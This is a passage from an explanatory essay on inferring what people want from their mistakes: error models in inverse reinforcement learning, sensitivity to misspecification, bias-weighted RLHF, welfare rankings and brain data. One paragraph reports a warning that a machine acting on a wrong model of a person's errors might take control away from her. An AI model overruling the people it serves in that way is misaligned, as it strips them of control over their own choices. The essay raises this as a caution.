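In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the error model from data, using simulated people with various biases. One of their methods included some tasks in which the program already knew what the person wanted. The program could learn the person's typical mistakes from those tasks, then allow for them when inferring what the person wanted in other tasks. The other method started by assuming that people are nearly optimal, then adjusted its model of how the person plans and its estimate of what they want together to fit the behaviour.

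Both methods rely on normative assumptions. We could pay the woman to collect coloured tokens, so that we know what she wants, and study her mistakes. But to apply the results to lunch, we would have to assume that she makes the same kinds of mistakes with cake. If we instead assume that her choices are near-optimal, the program is less likely to end up with the reversed explanation, but only because we have assumed that she mostly gets what she wants.

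The results were mixed. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network that stood in for the planner was inaccurate, and the losses from its inaccuracy outweighed the gains from learning. Networks have improved a great deal since 2019, so the inaccuracy may matter less now, but the method would still need the normative assumptions even with better networks.

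A person's mistakes can also change during the period we observe. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on inferring rewards from people who make mistakes assumed that their way of choosing stayed fixed. Someone new to a canteen might take cake for a week before discovering that the salad is good, so their early lunches are weaker evidence of what they want than their later ones.

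### How far can a wrong error model mislead?

No error model will be exactly right, so it would help to know which inaccuracies are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the standard models. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann choice will identify the best policy as long as, in every situation, the person takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes. This covers many kinds of mistake, but not those of the woman who usually takes cake automatically. The guarantee doesn't hold for an algorithm that assumes perfect choice.

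Getting $\beta$ wrong is also harmless for some purposes, because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards, not how they rank policies. But we can't use the size of those rewards to decide which of two people cares more about something.

Other errors can be much worse. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that even a tiny error in the discount factor can lead to a very different reward function. In 2022, they had presumed that an algorithm with nearly the right discount factor would learn nearly the right ranking of policies.

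For example, suppose an algorithm assumes that a woman's discount factor is 0.9. It could conclude that she gets a reward of 9,000 for entering a café and −10,000 for leaving one step later. These rewards cancel, since $9{,}000 - 0.9 \times 10{,}000 = 0$, so nothing she does can count against this conclusion. But if her real discount factor is 0.91, the visit is worth $9{,}000 - 9{,}100 = -100$. A machine that combined the learned rewards with the correct discount factor would try to keep her out of cafés, even if the real difference in reward between cake and salad is only 1.

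An algorithm biased towards small rewards would probably not make this mistake. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the problem, as long as the limits don't exclude the true one. Their theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that errors are usually this large. But it means we can't assume that a nearly correct model will give a nearly correct account of what someone wants.

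Small errors in measuring behaviour can matter too. Someone who takes cake 50.1 per cent of the time and someone who takes it 49.9 per cent of the time behave almost identically, but under Boltzmann choice they have opposite preferences. Confusing them does little harm if both are nearly indifferent, but it could do a lot of harm if they have strong preferences and choose very erratically.

Even the right model may not be enough to infer what people want if they don't discount the future at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that such people's behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy.

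### Giving less weight to doubtful answers

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let $\beta$ vary from one answer to the next. They asked a language model to estimate the probability $D$ that a bias had influenced a person's answer, then set

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which an answer starts to lose much of its influence and $k$ controls how sharply it does so. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, an answer with a 10 per cent chance of bias gets a $\beta$ of 0.98, and one with a 90 per cent chance gets 0.02. A low $\beta$ makes an answer count for little when the program learns its scores.

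This could work well for the woman who usually takes cake automatically. About 94 per cent of her cake choices are automatic ($0.75/0.8$), so if a judge could recognise those and give them almost no weight, most of the remaining choices would be for salad.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to trigger biases. In one example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They simulated people who gave the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained with the new method preferred the unbiased answers more often than one trained in the usual way, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

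The method still depends on someone deciding what counts as a bias. The researchers took the unbiased answers from existing sets of questions, and used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's verdicts where they tended to be wrong. The right answer to the Linda problem follows from the laws of probability, but we have no comparable standard for deciding whether a preference for cake is a mistake.

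Treating someone's behaviour as a mistake can justify overruling her. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. If its model of her errors were wrong, it might take control and give her things she didn't want. It is safer to state the normative assumptions openly so that she can object to them. One such assumption is that choices made after reflection count for more than hurried ones.

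### Ranking options without a utility function

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to judge welfare without inferring what lies behind people's choices. Option $x$ ranks above option $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. If she sometimes chooses each of them when both are available, neither ranks above the other.

For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay. Suppose a woman would pay up to \$10 for a bottle of wine after seeing a low number and up to \$15 after seeing a high one. She would always choose the bottle over \$8 and \$20 over the bottle, so the ranking determines both comparisons. It doesn't determine whether she would be better off with the bottle or \$12.

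The ranking can't contain a cycle, even for someone like the professor, whose preferences among three jobs formed one. If all three preferences belonged to the ranking and we offered her all three jobs at once, she would have to turn down a job that ranked above the one she took, which the definition rules out. If she takes the full professorship, for instance, her preference for the assistant professorship over it drops out of the ranking, because she has now chosen a full professorship when an assistant one was available.

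Bernheim and Rangel also proved that no other ranking can make more comparisons without sometimes overruling a choice. They still have to decide which choices are between the same options, since otherwise steak on Monday and steak on Tuesday could count as different meals. They suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if a planner chose on the person's behalf. A red car would still be red, so its colour belongs to the option. But if someone chooses differently depending on when she decides, the timing belongs to the circumstances, and her two choices count as conflicting evidence for the ranking.

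This approach has a drawback when people choose erratically. The woman with the automatic habit sometimes takes cake and sometimes salad, so the approach doesn't rank either above the other. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to exclude some choices if they can justify doing so, but excluding her automatic choices wouldn't help, since she still takes cake 20 per cent of the time when she thinks about it. If we treated every slip as a choice, a single slip could leave two options unranked. An error model such as Boltzmann choice handles slips much better, but it can lead us to overrule choices that weren't slips.

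### Looking inside the brain

Bernheim doubts that brain activity can replace choice as a measure of welfare. Researchers associate activity in a brain region with pleasure only because people choose things that produce that activity or report pleasure when it occurs, so the activity can't independently show whether those choices and reports are right. Reports can also be misleading, because a man who uses 4 on a happiness scale from 1 to 7 to mean a typical day might still answer 4 after his life has improved. If someone always chose A over B, however the options were presented, and a brain measure ranked B higher, Bernheim would assume that the measure had missed something.

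Bernheim sees more promise in using brain data to identify choices based on bad information. Economists already disregard a choice if someone lied to the chooser about the options, so they could also disregard one if her brain had misread the facts. He and Rangel applied this idea to addiction. A recovering alcoholic might drink whenever he is with other drinkers, but at other times gladly commit himself to not drinking. Addictive drugs directly trigger the dopamine signal for a reward prediction error, so the brain keeps registering a pleasant surprise and learns to expect too much pleasure from drinking when it encounters cues associated with it. They therefore give more weight to the commitment than to the drinking.

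The conclusion depends on this account of dopamine, but dopamine also responds to surprises unrelated to reward. The conclusion also depends on the view that only informed choices should guide judgements about welfare, which is reasonable but isn't a finding about the brain.

Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that brain data can distinguish between two models that fit the same choices but predict different brain activity. But no data can determine which choices should count towards someone's welfare. Sometimes brain data aren't necessary. Zhu notes that Britain passed its Tobacco and Vapes Act in 2026 without using brain measurements to justify it. Surveys already showed that most smokers wanted to stop.

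Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking at someone's brain activity would help us infer what she wants. Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She might want to win his money and think she has the better hand, based on the cards. Or she might want to flatter him by losing and think he has the better hand, based on his confidence. If we could see whether her estimate used the cards or his behaviour, we could tell which she wanted. But we would first have to know which activity in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob.

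Similarly, recordings might show that the woman at lunch compares the options on only a quarter of days. That would support the model in which she usually takes cake automatically. To conclude that she wants salad, we would still have to assume that the choices she thinks about, rather than the automatic ones, show what she wants.
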